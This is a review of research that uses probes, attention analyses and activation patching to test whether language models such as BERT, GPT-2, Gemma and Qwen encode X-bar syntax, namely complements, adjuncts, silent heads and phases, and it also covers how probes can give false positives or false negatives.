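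In a second experiment, 25 people used a seven-point scale to rate how argument-like the prepositional phrase was in each of 305 sentences. After correction for how each person used the scale, "into a frog" in "The witch turned him into a frog" scored 0.57, "from home" in "Amanda shuttled the children from home" scored −0.1, and "in a hurry" in "The children hid in a hurry" scored −0.41. The best model used word2vec, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 and accounted for about a third of their variation. The best model with ELMo's contextual vectors reached 0.61, so context again made no visible difference. The ratings suggest that graded scores would be a better target for a probe than a choice between two labels.

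### Steering "with" phrases in Gemma-2

*Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2025) looks for the parts of a model that influence what a prepositional phrase modifies. It uses Gemma-2, a decoder-only model with two billion parameters, and 100 prompts written for the study. One prompt mentions that a carpenter has a saw and a beam has a notch, then ends with "The carpenter cuts the beam with a". If the model continues with "saw", the phrase describes the cutting and attaches to the verb. If it continues with "notch", the phrase describes the beam and attaches to the noun.

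Gemma-2 predicted the instrument in 75% of cases, the attribute of the noun in 4% and some other word in 21%. Every attention head adds a vector to the hidden state, and the model scores each possible next word by the dot product of that word's vector with the final hidden state. To find the source of the preference for instruments, the researchers therefore computed the dot product of each of the 208 heads' outputs with the vectors for "notch" and "saw", and subtracted one result from the other. One head in the first layer raised the scores of instruments relative to attributes much more than the other heads did.

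They then multiplied that attention head's value vectors, the information it passes on from other tokens, by negative numbers from −1 to −5. The share of instruments fell to 33%, while attributes rose to 36% and other words to about 31%. That is a large effect for one attention head, but only part of the share that instruments lost went to attributes.

It is also doubtful that this attention head deals with attachment. It is in the first layer, where the input vectors contain no information about the surrounding words, so it cannot detect that the saw belongs to the carpenter. It could respond to nouns that name tools, or to a noun's position, since the template introduces the instrument before the attribute. Swapping the two opening sentences would easily test whether position matters.

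Even with that check, the experiment would not test the contrast between complements and adjuncts. "With a notch" is an adjunct of the noun, and "with a saw" is usually analysed as an adjunct of the verb, despite the iteration test. The two readings differ in which phrase the adjunct belongs to, as in the binoculars sentence, and a UD tree shows that difference too. A test of the X-bar contrast would need both continuations to attach to the same head. "She waited for a" would work, since the model can continue it with "bus", which makes the phrase a complement, or "week", which makes it an adjunct.

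### Subjects and objects

Objects (complements of the verb) and subjects (specifiers of the clause) are easier to label than prepositional phrases, but subjects and objects also differ in non-structural ways, such as animacy. Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, extracted about a million subject-object pairs from film subtitles. Their automatic labels marked 93% of the subjects as animate, compared with 11% of the objects. A probe that detected only animacy would therefore separate most subjects from most objects.

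Deng and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on English text with artificial subject and object markers, then probed the hidden states for animacy, definiteness and whether the argument was a pronoun. The probes were more accurate for subjects than for objects. But each probe was given only subjects or only objects, so the result does not show whether the hidden states encode the difference between them.

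Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, used people as both subject and object, so that animacy could not distinguish the two. For example, they paired "which customer the waitress served" with the implausible "which waitress the customer served". For each model they picked the attention head that gave the most weight from the verb to the subject. The average weights were 0.53 to the subject and 0.18 to the object in GPT-2 small, and 0.68 and 0.06 in RoBERTa-large. They hardly changed in the implausible versions, so these attention heads do not depend on who usually serves whom. But the subject always stands between the object and the verb in these sentences, so an attention head that favoured the nearest noun would produce the same weights.

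Passives help separate a noun's grammatical position from its role in the event. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with a reversed version, "The author saved the lawyer", and a passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer". In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the reversed version was closer to the original than the passive was, whereas human raters judged the passive more similar. The models' result is compatible with X-bar theory, since a specifier is a grammatical position that either participant can fill. However, it is weak support for the theory because the reversed sentence also has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by".

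McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, provide stronger evidence, because they changed the representation and observed what the model did. They approximate a model's vector for a sentence as a sum of terms, each combining a word's vector with a vector for its position. In the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the position "subject adjective" to "object adjective", and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The approximation also worked for "scientist" as a subject when they had fitted it only to sentences with "scientist" in other positions, which suggests that the model encodes the position separately from the word. The distinction between subject and object therefore affects behaviour. But the positions form a list without levels, so the result is also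 consistent with a flat clause that contains a subject and an object.

Adjuncts rarely appear in this work. An exception is *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026), which covers four decoder-only models of up to 57 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The task is to find the phrase that answers a question such as "Who took a walk?" With the transformer layers frozen, linear probes reached an F1 of 36 to 45, compared with 24 to 26 for untrained models. These scores pool all roles, so they do not show whether arguments and adjuncts differ as groups.

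The neuron experiments address that question slightly more directly. Griffiths and Musolesi disabled the neurons most associated with one role, fine-tuned the model and measured how well it still found that role. For time phrases, F1 fell by 2.4 to 4.9 points in all four models. For place it did not change, and for manner it stayed the same or rose slightly. Similar effects for all three would be more likely if the models treated adjuncts as one class. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and F1 for place and manner was below 4% in every model, so the lack of a drop for those two roles means little.

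### Do the arguments belong to the verb or to the construction?

The head of a phrase determines which complements it takes. "Put" requires an object and a place, and "think" takes a clause. Language models learn some of these preferences. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports that, after verbs like "think", models preferred a full clause to a nominal, such as "the guest's leaving" in "He thinks the guest's leaving". This evidence comes from the models' preferences between sentences, not from their hidden states.

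"He sneezed the napkin off the table" is a problem for this view. "Sneeze" normally takes no object, and it seems implausible that the verb has a special meaning that requires one. According to construction grammar, the pattern of subject, verb, object and path itself means that someone causes something to move. The pattern supplies the object and the path, and "sneeze" only specifies how the movement happens. Linguists call such patterns argument structure constructions.

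Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, adapted an experiment in which people sort sentences by meaning. They generated sets of 16 English sentences that combine four verbs with four constructions:

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Transitive | Anita threw the hammer |
| Ditransitive | Chris threw Linda the pencil |
| Caused motion | Pat threw the keys onto the roof |
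| Resultative | Lyn threw the box apart |

For each sentence, the researchers averaged the hidden states of all tokens at the second-to-last layer, then used an algorithm to group the averages into four clusters. They counted how many sentences would have to change clusters for the grouping to match the verbs exactly, and how many for it to match the constructions. The clusters from a model trained on one million words were closer to a grouping by verb. Those from models trained on 10 million words or more were closer to a grouping by construction, as were the groups made by native English speakers.

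The averaging favours this outcome because the verb contributes only one of the vectors, while sentences with the same construction have similar lengths and the same sequence of word categories. Li and colleagues also tested nonsense sentences modelled on "He daxed her the norp", and report that RoBERTa associates the construction with a meaning even without familiar words. This is better evidence that the construction itself contributes meaning, since no known verb can supply it.

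*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) used 800 sentences from published fiction in place of generated ones to compare ditransitives, resultatives, caused motion and the "way" construction, as in "He fought his way to the top". Linear probes on single tokens identified the construction with over 90% accuracy from layer 2 onward, whether the token was the subject, the verb, the object or a determiner. The constructions formed the most distinct clusters at layer 4.

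But the researchers found the sentences by searching for patterns of word categories, such as a verb, a possessive and "way". A probe could identify these patterns without any representation of argument structure, and the only baseline is the 25% expected from guessing. The reported scores near 25% at layer 1 are also puzzling. If "way" counts as the object, that word alone identifies one of the four constructions, so a probe on the object should reach about 50% at any layer, even if it is guessing among the other three.

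Neither study distinguishes between the two views, because the sentences also differ in their complements. A ditransitive has two noun phrases after the verb on either view. X-bar theory can also assign a tree to the napkin sentence, so the dispute is mainly about whether the verb or the construction requires the object and the path. One test would be to train a probe on verbs that clearly select a path and apply it to verbs like "sneeze". If the probe classified "off the table" as a complement after "sneezed", the construction would matter more than what the verb normally selects.

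### A test across categories

A clean test of complements against adjuncts would keep the head, the preposition, the length of the phrase and its distance from the head the same:

| Head | Complement | Adjunct |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | waited for a bus | waited for a week |
| Noun | the attack on Rome | the attack on Sunday |
| Adjective | good at chess | good at times |

The researcher would train the probe on verbs and test it on nouns and adjectives. Success would be evidence for a common structure across categories. If probes worked only on the category they were trained on, that would be evidence against it.

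All three adjuncts in the table name a time, so the probe could succeed in every category by learning to recognise times. The data would need other adjuncts, such as "the attack on foot" and "good at heart", and complements that name times, as in "waited for the weekend", where the weekend is what someone is waiting for. The test phrases should contain heads and nouns absent from the training data. Because word2vec did so well on verbs and prepositions, a second classifier should receive only the words' starting vectors, to show how much the context adds.

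Word order affects which hidden state a probe should read. In English, a probe on a decoder-only model has to read the state at the end of the phrase, because "bus" or "week" comes after "waited". In Japanese, complements and adjuncts come before the verb, so the hidden state at the verb can contain information about both. Testing both orders would show whether the probe has learned something about complements or only about what tends to follow a head.

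Specifiers need a different comparison. "The army's destruction of the city" and "the city's destruction by the army" describe the same event, but "the city" is the complement in the first and the specifier in the second. Active and passive sentences differ in the same way. Researchers could therefore take a probe trained on subjects and objects in clauses and test it on noun phrases like these, where a phrase's syntactic position does not determine its semantic role.

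Passing these tests would show that a model distinguishes the three kinds of phrase, but not that it represents them as joining at different levels. Testing that would also require phrases containing both a complement and an adjunct, which X-bar theory places at different distances from the head.

Very little research addresses this question. Kim and colleagues used pretrained vectors to predict whether prepositional phrases were complements or adjuncts, but only for verbs, only in English and with labels that ignore the noun. Nobody appears to have trained a probe to separate complements from adjuncts in one category and tested it on another, in either word order. Research on subjects and objects has likewise covered only clauses and has not tested whether the distinction carries over to noun phrases.

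## Do models register silent heads and clause layers that no word spells out?

In generative syntax, clauses have layers whose heads can be silent. "She thinks he ate", for example, is analysed as containing a silent complementiser because speakers can also say "She thinks that he ate". A transformer computes no hidden state for a missing word, so any evidence that a language model registers a silent head has to come from the vectors of the surrounding words.

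### Holding the dependency distance fixed

Researchers would need a large treebank to train a probe on trees with silent heads, and syntacticians would disagree about many of those trees. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, avoids the problem by training a structural probe on dependency distances, as Hewitt and Manning did. Kennedy then tests the probe on pairs of sentences whose dependency trees match but whose generative trees differ.

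If the probe predicts a longer distance between two words when the generative tree has an extra layer between them, it cannot have learned that difference from the dependency trees it was trained on, because those trees do not contain the extra layer.

However, the "something other" could be a difference in word choice, word order or meaning rather than the extra layer. Probes never reproduce their training distances exactly, and any of these differences could change their errors, so the two kinds of sentence have to match in all three.

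### "Seemed to annoy" and "wanted to annoy"

Kennedy first compares "They seemed to annoy him" with "They wanted to annoy him". Syntacticians call "seem" a raising verb and "want" a control verb. In both sentences, "they" are the ones who annoy someone. "Want" gives them a second role, as the ones who want something, but "seem" adds no role. "There" refers to nothing and so cannot want anything, which is why "There seemed to be a mouse in the house" is acceptable English but "There wanted to be a mouse in the house" is not.

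On the analysis that Kennedy adopts, "they" starts out as the subject of "annoy" and moves up to become the subject of "seemed". With "wanted", the lower clause has its own silent subject, which syntacticians write as PRO, and the clause is a complementiser phrase (CP) instead of a bare tense phrase (TP):

```
They seemed  [TP  to annoy him]
They wanted  [CP  C  [TP  PRO to annoy him]]
```

In Kennedy's trees, the CP layer adds two edges to the path from "they" to every word of the lower clause. The Universal Dependencies (UD) trees of the two sentences are identical.

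Kennedy combined six raising verbs (appear, seem, happen, begin, continue, tend) and six control verbs (want, expect, wish, like, hate, promise) with pronoun subjects, 61 lower verbs and a set of objects. This produced 33,120 sentences. The models were two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, with a probe at the layer where it recovered dependency links best. Kennedy discarded a word pair whenever the probe's tree had the relevant links wrong, which left 88% of the pairs. The averages over all eight models were:

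| Word pair | Links in the UD tree | Raising | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| they – annoy | 2 | 1.82 | 2.04 |
| they – to | 3 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
| they – him | 3 | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| annoy – him (baseline) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The distances from "they" are longer with control verbs, as expected from the extra clause layer. The baseline pair is inside the lower clause, where the two trees are the same, and its distance does not change. When each model was tested separately, the difference in distance between the subject and the lower verb was statistically significant in seven models and fell just short in GPT-2 medium.

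The infinitival "to" is the exception. It heads the TP, and the extra CP is above the TP, so the distance from "they" should increase as much for "to" as for "annoy". The average increase was only about half as large, and it was significant in just two individual models, RoBERTa-large and the larger Qwen2.5. Kennedy suggests that "to" has so little meaning that its vector may encode structure differently. That may be right, but then the effect is clearest for words with meaning, although the theory places the extra layer above all of them.

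### What else separates raising from control

Each class has only six verbs, so a few unusual ones could produce a difference between the classes. Having many sentences does not reduce this risk, because all 33,120 use the same twelve verbs. Kennedy accounts for this by giving each verb its own average in the statistical model, and the difference between the classes is larger than expected from the variation among verbs. Kennedy also concedes that classifying "begin" and "continue" as raising verbs is contentious.

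The two groups of verbs also differ in meaning, which is a more serious problem that adding verbs would not solve. All six control verbs describe something that a person wants, feels, expects or undertakes, and none of the raising verbs do. The control verb also gives "they" a second thematic role (the part that a participant plays in an event). Kennedy accepts that the longer distance could come from this extra role instead of the extra layer. She replies that syntax and meaning are hard to separate, and that under either explanation the models have linguistic knowledge beyond the dependency tree.

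That is a reasonable defence of the claim that the models encode more than dependencies, but it does not help decide whether they register a silent complementiser. Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, which has no movement, treats the difference between raising and control as mainly one of meaning and has no extra clausal layer in either complement. A model that encoded only who wants what would fit that theory and still produce Kennedy's distances.

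GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 are decoder-only models, so the vector for "they", the first word, is the same whether "seemed" or "wanted" follows. Any change in the distance must come from the vector at "annoy". The effect is at least as large in some of these models as in bidirectional models. The two distances are 1.69 and 1.86 in GPT-2 small, and 2.30 and 2.66 in the larger Qwen2.5.

This also weakens the baseline. Suppose the vector of every word after "wanted" carries some of that verb's meaning. This would change the distance from "they", which comes before the verb, to "annoy", which comes after it. But "annoy" and "him" would both carry that meaning, so it would largely cancel out when the probe subtracts one vector from the other. An unchanged baseline is therefore consistent with either an extra clause layer or shared information from the verb.

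A test could keep the verb constant by using "promise". It is a control verb when people promise to do something, but a raising verb in "The films promised to entertain him", since films cannot make promises. "They promised to entertain him" can be either. A preceding sentence about films or clowns would determine the reading without changing any word in the test sentence. The two readings would still differ in their number of thematic roles, so the test could rule out the verb's identity, but not the extra role, as the cause of any difference found.

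### Questions from clauses of different sizes

A companion study varies the size of the complement more directly. Kennedy, in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, applied Hewitt and Manning's own probe for BERT-large to questions such as these:

| Complement | Question | Edges from "what" to the lower verb |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | about 11 |
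| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | about 13 |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | about 15 |

"What" is the object of the lower verb in all three, so the dependency distance is always 1. Kennedy also embedded infinitival and finite clauses twice, as in "What did you expect her to want him to eat?", and lengthened the subjects to vary the number of words between "what" and the lower verb.

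Kennedy analysed only the 4,034 questions, out of 18,252, in which the probe linked "what" to the correct verb. This affects the averages. A minimum spanning tree includes a link only if it is short compared with the alternatives, so questions in which the probe placed "what" far from its verb were the most likely to be excluded.

In the remaining questions, finite complements gave clearly longer distances than the other two kinds. That fits their extra CP layer, but Kennedy acknowledges that BERT might simply be sensitive to finiteness. She replies that infinitival complements also gave longer distances than bare ones, although neither is finite.

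The published coefficients do not support this reply very well. They predict a longer distance for infinitivals than for bare clauses only when more than seven words separate "what" from the verb. In shorter questions, including the examples in the table, they predict the opposite. They also predict that "what" is closer to the verb in doubly embedded infinitivals than in single finite clauses at every length tested, although Kennedy's trees have about 18 edges for the doubly embedded infinitivals and 15 for the finite clauses. Only 268 doubly embedded infinitivals remained in the analysis, so that comparison is weak on its own. But finiteness, or just the difference between "eat" and "ate", explains the overall pattern better than the number of layers does.

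### Phases and a reversal in thirteen models

Chen and Chin used the same three types of question on a larger scale. Each of their 1,000 items consists of a bare, an infinitival and a finite question with the same subjects and lower verb. They measured the distances at every layer of 13 decoder-only models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

Their predictions come from phases, which in Chomsky's later work are stretches of structure that the grammar completes as units. Once a phase is complete, later operations can reach only its head and its edge, where the specifier sits. A question word that starts inside a phase must therefore stop at the edge before moving further. English has two phase heads, the complementiser C and a "light verb", written v, which introduces the subject of a transitive verb. Both v and the lower C are always silent in these sentences.

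Every question in the set contains the phase of the main verb. In Chen and Chin's analysis, a bare complement adds no phase, an infinitival complement adds the vP around its verb, and a finite complement adds both a vP and a CP. "What" therefore crosses one, two or three phase boundaries as it moves to the front of the question.

Chen and Chin measured two distances:

- From "what" to the lower subject, "him" or "he". This distance should grow with the number of phases in between.
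- From the lower subject to its verb, "eat" or "ate". This distance should be longer in the infinitival than in the bare question, because the edge of a vP separates the two words. In the finite question the same edge separates them, but a CP also contains both, and Chen and Chin assume that sharing a phase brings words closer together.

The distance from "what" to the subject was longest in the finite questions in all 13 models, and it was longer in the infinitival questions than in the bare ones in only 10. The distance from the subject to its verb was shorter in the finite questions than in the bare ones and longer in the infinitival ones, in all 13 models and at most layers in each. The effects are modest, at about 0.1 to 0.5 on distances of about 2 to 3.

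Chen and Chin argue that simpler explanations cannot account for this reversal. They count one dependency link between the subject and the verb in all three questions, so dependency distance cannot explain the differences. Word distance could explain the infinitival increase, since "to" stands between "him" and "eat". It cannot explain the finite decrease, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate". If more structure always meant more distance, the finite question would not have the shortest distance.

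The verbs differ in meaning, as they did in Kennedy's study. Finite clauses follow verbs such as "think" and "claim", and infinitivals follow verbs such as "expect" and "want". To control for this, Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?" The distance between subject and verb was again longer in the infinitival question in every model, by 0.19 to 0.39. But "expect" does not take a bare complement, so the comparison with the bare question still involves different verbs. In four models, the distance was now slightly longer in the finite question than in the bare one, so the reversal disappeared. Chen and Chin attribute this to "expect" being less typical with a finite clause.

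### Where Universal Dependencies attaches "him"

The argument from the reversal depends on the dependency distance being constant, and under the UD guidelines it is not. Universal Dependencies' *xcomp*, the guideline page on complements without a subject of their own, has the example "We expect them to change their minds". It makes "them" the object of "expect", not the subject of "change". UD treats "They made them go" in the same way. In a finite clause such as "he ate", by contrast, "he" depends directly on "ate". The distances are therefore:

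| Word pair | Source of the tree | see him eat | expect him to eat | think he ate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| him/he – eat/ate | Chen and Chin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | UD guidelines | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| what – him/he | Chen and Chin | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | UD guidelines | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Chen and Chin checked their sentences with an automatic parser, which found a constant distance between subject and verb in 98.8% of items. But the parser uses an older scheme related to Stanford Dependencies. They state that this scheme agrees with UD on the relevant links, although the UD guidelines attach "him" differently. Chen and Chin also note that attaching the pronoun to the higher verb would lengthen the distance, and reply that their design only needs the distance to be constant. Under UD, however, the pronoun attaches to the higher verb in the bare and infinitival questions and to the lower verb in the finite one. Kennedy's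 dependency trees for the same kinds of question also show this difference.

The probes learned from a UD treebank. If its annotators followed the guidelines, a perfect probe would place the subject closer to the verb in "think he ate" than in "see him eat". That is the finite decrease that Chen and Chin attribute to phases. This leaves the infinitival increase, which they accept the intervening "to" could explain. The two halves of the reversal could therefore have separate and fairly ordinary causes. The comparison with "expect" in both questions does not rule this out, because UD predicts a longer distance in the infinitival there as well.

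The distance from "what" to the subject is harder to explain in this way. By the guidelines it should be shorter in the finite question, but it was longer in every model. Left-to-right processing suggests a possible reason. "What" opens every question, so its vector is identical in all three, and nothing in it can depend on whether "what" is the object of the main verb or of a lower one. In a simple question such as "What did she eat?", it belongs to the main verb. If the probe places it there by default, the expected distances are:

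```
what – see – him             2 links
what – expect – him          2 links
what – think – ate – he      3 links
```

This would make the finite distance the longest and leave the infinitival distance about the same as the bare one, which is close to what Chen and Chin found. They instead attribute the weak infinitival effect to their parser, which sometimes assigned a shorter path in those questions.

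Nobody has tested the dependency explanation, but a researcher could easily do so by changing the training trees so that "him" always depends on the lower verb, retraining the probes and applying them to the same questions. If the reversal still appeared, the attachment of "him" could not be its cause.

Word forms could also matter, since "him" becomes "he" and "eat" becomes "ate" only in the finite question. Three of the seven lower subjects in Chen and Chin's list, such as "the student", never change form, but the paper gives no separate results for them. They would be particularly useful in a decoder-only model, where the vector at "student" in "What did she think the student" can depend only on those six words. Any difference from the vector at "student" in "What did she see the student" would have to come from "think" and "see". When the main verb is "expect" in both questions, the words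 up to "student" are identical, so the distance from "what" to "student" must also be identical, whatever clause follows.

### Replacing the main verb inside the model

Chen and Chin answer the objection about word forms with activation patching. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a finite question and store the hidden state at its main verb, such as "think".
2. Run the model on the matching infinitival question, "What did she expect him to eat?", and put the stored state in place of the state at "expect" in an early layer.
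3. Let the later layers continue from there, and measure the two distances again.

They also did the reverse, inserting the state of an infinitival verb into a finite question. The probe compares the same words before and after the patch, so a change in distance cannot come from replacing "him" with "he" or from removing "to".

If the models represent phases, inserting "think" should increase the distance from "what" to "him" and decrease the distance from "him" to "eat". Inserting "expect" into the finite question should do the opposite. All four predicted shifts occurred in 8 of the 13 models. The distance from "what" to the subject shifted as predicted in both directions in 11 models, and the distance from the subject to its verb did so in 10. Typical shifts were 0.2 to 0.6, though each figure is the largest significant change among a few neighbouring layers, so an average would be smaller.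 Replacing a verb with another from the same class, such as one infinitival verb with another, had smaller effects in no consistent direction.

The failures follow no obvious pattern of size or family. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from "what" moved the wrong way in both directions. In Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, inserting a finite-clause verb increased the distance between subject and verb instead of decreasing it. Chen and Chin say they have no principled explanation for why these models differ. For Qwen3-4B, they suggest the original reversal may reflect surface features or length more than phases.

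The patch is good evidence that the main verb and the type of clause it takes affect how the models represent the following words, but it does not distinguish the phase explanation from the dependency explanation. "Think" does not take a person as its object, so inserting it should make "him" look more like the subject of "eat" and less like the object of the verb before it. On the dependency explanation, this would bring "him" closer to "eat" and move it away from "what", which the phase explanation also predicts.

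The effects were strongest when Chen and Chin patched the first layer, where the state at a verb contains little information from its context. The patch is therefore close to swapping the words themselves, which would give "What did she think him to eat?" Few English speakers would accept that sentence, so some of the change could be a response to the mismatch. The swaps within a class do not control for this, because they mostly leave a well-formed question. A better control would insert a verb that takes neither kind of clause, such as "sleep". If it produced the same shifts as "think", clause type would not explain them.

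### What phase theory does and does not predict

Phase theory restricts which operations can reach which words, but it does not predict distances between vectors. Chen and Chin therefore add an assumption, which they call phase-internal cohesion, that a model represents words in the same completed phase as closer together than their position in the tree alone would suggest. They cite work that treats phases as the domains for agreement and case, and eye-tracking evidence that readers integrate material at the ends of clauses.

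The explanation of the finite question depends heavily on the assumption. The edge of the vP increases the distance between "he" and "ate" while the shared CP reduces it, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. The same two effects could therefore also have explained a finite distance longer than the bare one. Chen and Chin present cohesion as only one possible account and base their main claim on the reversal. This is a sensible priority, but UD attachment and the word "to" might explain the reversal.

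The bare question is also an unreliable baseline, because syntacticians disagree about its structure. Chen and Chin analyse "him eat" as a verb phrase with a subject and no vP, whereas Kennedy analyses it as a vP. If Kennedy is right, the complement may already contain a phase, and the longer infinitival distance needs another explanation. Chen and Chin correctly reply that the finite distance is shorter than the infinitival one whatever the structure of the bare question, but this comparison only orders two conditions and no longer shows a reversal.

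Chen and Chin's data also allow a rough comparison with Kennedy's finding that control adds distance. They class "want", "allow" and "need" as verbs that control a silent PRO in the lower clause, and "expect" as a verb that does not. The infinitival increase was larger with the three control verbs in six models, smaller in five and equal in two. This mixed result does not necessarily contradict Kennedy's finding, because the three verbs seem to behave like "expect". "She wanted there to be cake" is fine, and so are the equivalents with "allow" and "need", which suggests that none of these verbs requires a thematic role for the noun phrase after it. If so, a theory with silent subjects would predict no difference. "Persuade", which rejects "there", would make a better comparison.

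Evidence from models' predictions is less favourable to silent structure. Koo and Kim (2026), in *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models*, adapted an experiment on human reading that compares two phrases:

- the manager who the consultant claimed that the new proposal had pleased
- the manager who the consultant's claim about the new proposal had pleased

People read "pleased" faster in the first phrase. The usual explanation is that "who" stops at the edge of the CP that begins with "that", which leaves a silent copy closer to the verb. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, all decoder-only models, did not assign "pleased" a higher probability in the first phrase, and one of them showed the opposite pattern. These models are old, and the experiment had only 24 items. The human advantage may also come from memory limits that affect a transformer less, since its attention heads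 can draw directly on "who". The result therefore neither supports nor rules out silent copies in the hidden states.

### Layered clauses and the X-bar schema

If a better experiment showed that models place words further apart when a silent CP lies between them, that would be evidence for layered clauses and for a particular view of which verbs take which complements. It would not yet be evidence for the X-bar schema, which describes how any head combines with its complement and specifier but leaves open which heads a language has. The schema would fit equally well if "want" took a TP and "seem" took a CP. Phases are a further addition, which Chomsky proposed after replacing the X-bar template with bare phrase structure.

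The distance between two words also cannot show that the extra layer has a head. A constituency tree without heads could contain one more node between "they" and "annoy" and produce the same result. Since silent heads can turn almost any grouping into an X-bar tree, a test should check whether the silent element behaves like a head that speakers sometimes pronounce. These experiments partly meet that requirement, because the researchers took their silent heads from existing syntactic analyses and stated in advance which distances should grow.

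The complementiser "that" would allow a more direct test, because English speakers can pronounce it or leave it out after "think". If "She thinks he ate" has a silent C, its embedded clause has the same layers as the one in "She thinks that he ate". Researchers could look for a component of the hidden state at "ate" that reliably distinguishes "She thinks that he ate" from "He ate", and then check whether it is also present in "She thinks he ate". The component would have to be absent when the same words form two sentences, as in "She thinks. He ate." Otherwise it might only record that a verb of thinking came earlier.

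## How can a probe find structure that is absent, or miss structure that is present?

A probe's score depends on the hidden states, the probe itself, and the sentences used to train and test it. A high score can be a false positive if the probe supplied the structure itself or picked up a cue that usually accompanies it. The probe can also give a false negative when the hidden states contain the structure in a form it cannot read.

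### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe that labels "student" as a noun may have read that category from the hidden state, or it may have recognised the word and learned from its training labels that it is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, estimated how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "student" might count as a verb in every sentence and "of" as an adjective. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

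Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they call the gap between a probe's two accuracies its selectivity:

```
selectivity  =  accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

linear classifier                      97.2 − 71.2  =  26.0
network with one hidden layer          97.3 − 92.8  =   4.5
```

The two probes predict real parts of speech almost equally well, but the network also memorises most of the randomly assigned ones, which makes its 97.3% accuracy weaker evidence about the hidden states. The hidden states came from ELMo, an older recurrent model, so the exact figures don't carry over to transformers.

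The control task for dependency links randomly assigns each word to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and keeps that assignment wherever the word occurs. A probe that scores pairs of words with a single matrix correctly identified 89.0% of the real heads and 82.4% of the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 6.6 points. A probe with one hidden layer identified 92.3% of the real heads and 93.0% of the random ones, so it learned the random links slightly better than the real ones.

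Making a probe smaller can raise its selectivity. When the part-of-speech network had 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and its accuracy fell by just 0.1 points. The best layer can also depend on whether probes are compared by accuracy or by selectivity. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

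*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy is to memorise each word's label, so subtracting control-task accuracy from real-task accuracy does not measure how well a probe can learn a rule that depends on context. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information needed to encode the labels given the hidden states, which also reflects how hard the labels are to extract.

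Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut, a state's position in the chain of reasoning. Its probes predict which hidden states from the chain will help a model answer correctly when patched into it. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from position alone. To control for this, the study trained new probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 original probes outperformed the corresponding probes trained on shuffled labels.

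A similar control would work for complements and adjuncts. Kim and colleagues used labels that depended only on the verb and the preposition. A researcher could instead label whole phrases, then shuffle the labels among phrases that share both words, such as "waited for a bus" and "waited for a week". A probe that used only the verb and the preposition would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

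### When the probe relies on meaning

In "cats chase mice", a probe might link "chase" to "mice" from knowing that cats chase mice, rather than from the syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for this with invented words like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They trained probes on normal English sentences from a Universal Dependencies (UD) treebank. In the test sentences, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords that had the same endings, where such pseudowords were available, which left the correct trees unchanged.

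They used two probes on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which they scored by rank correlation. The other was the parser from *A tale of a probe and a parser*, which has the same parameters but is trained to recover the tree's links rather than the distances between all pairs of words. The parser's average UUAS, the share of links it recovers, fell by 15.4 points on the invented words. With BERT, its UUAS was still 20.4 points higher than that of a baseline that had only context-free word vectors and each word's position.

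The structural probe's results were closer to those of baselines that ignore the words. One of these, the majority baseline, uses the most frequent links in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline in rank correlation shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

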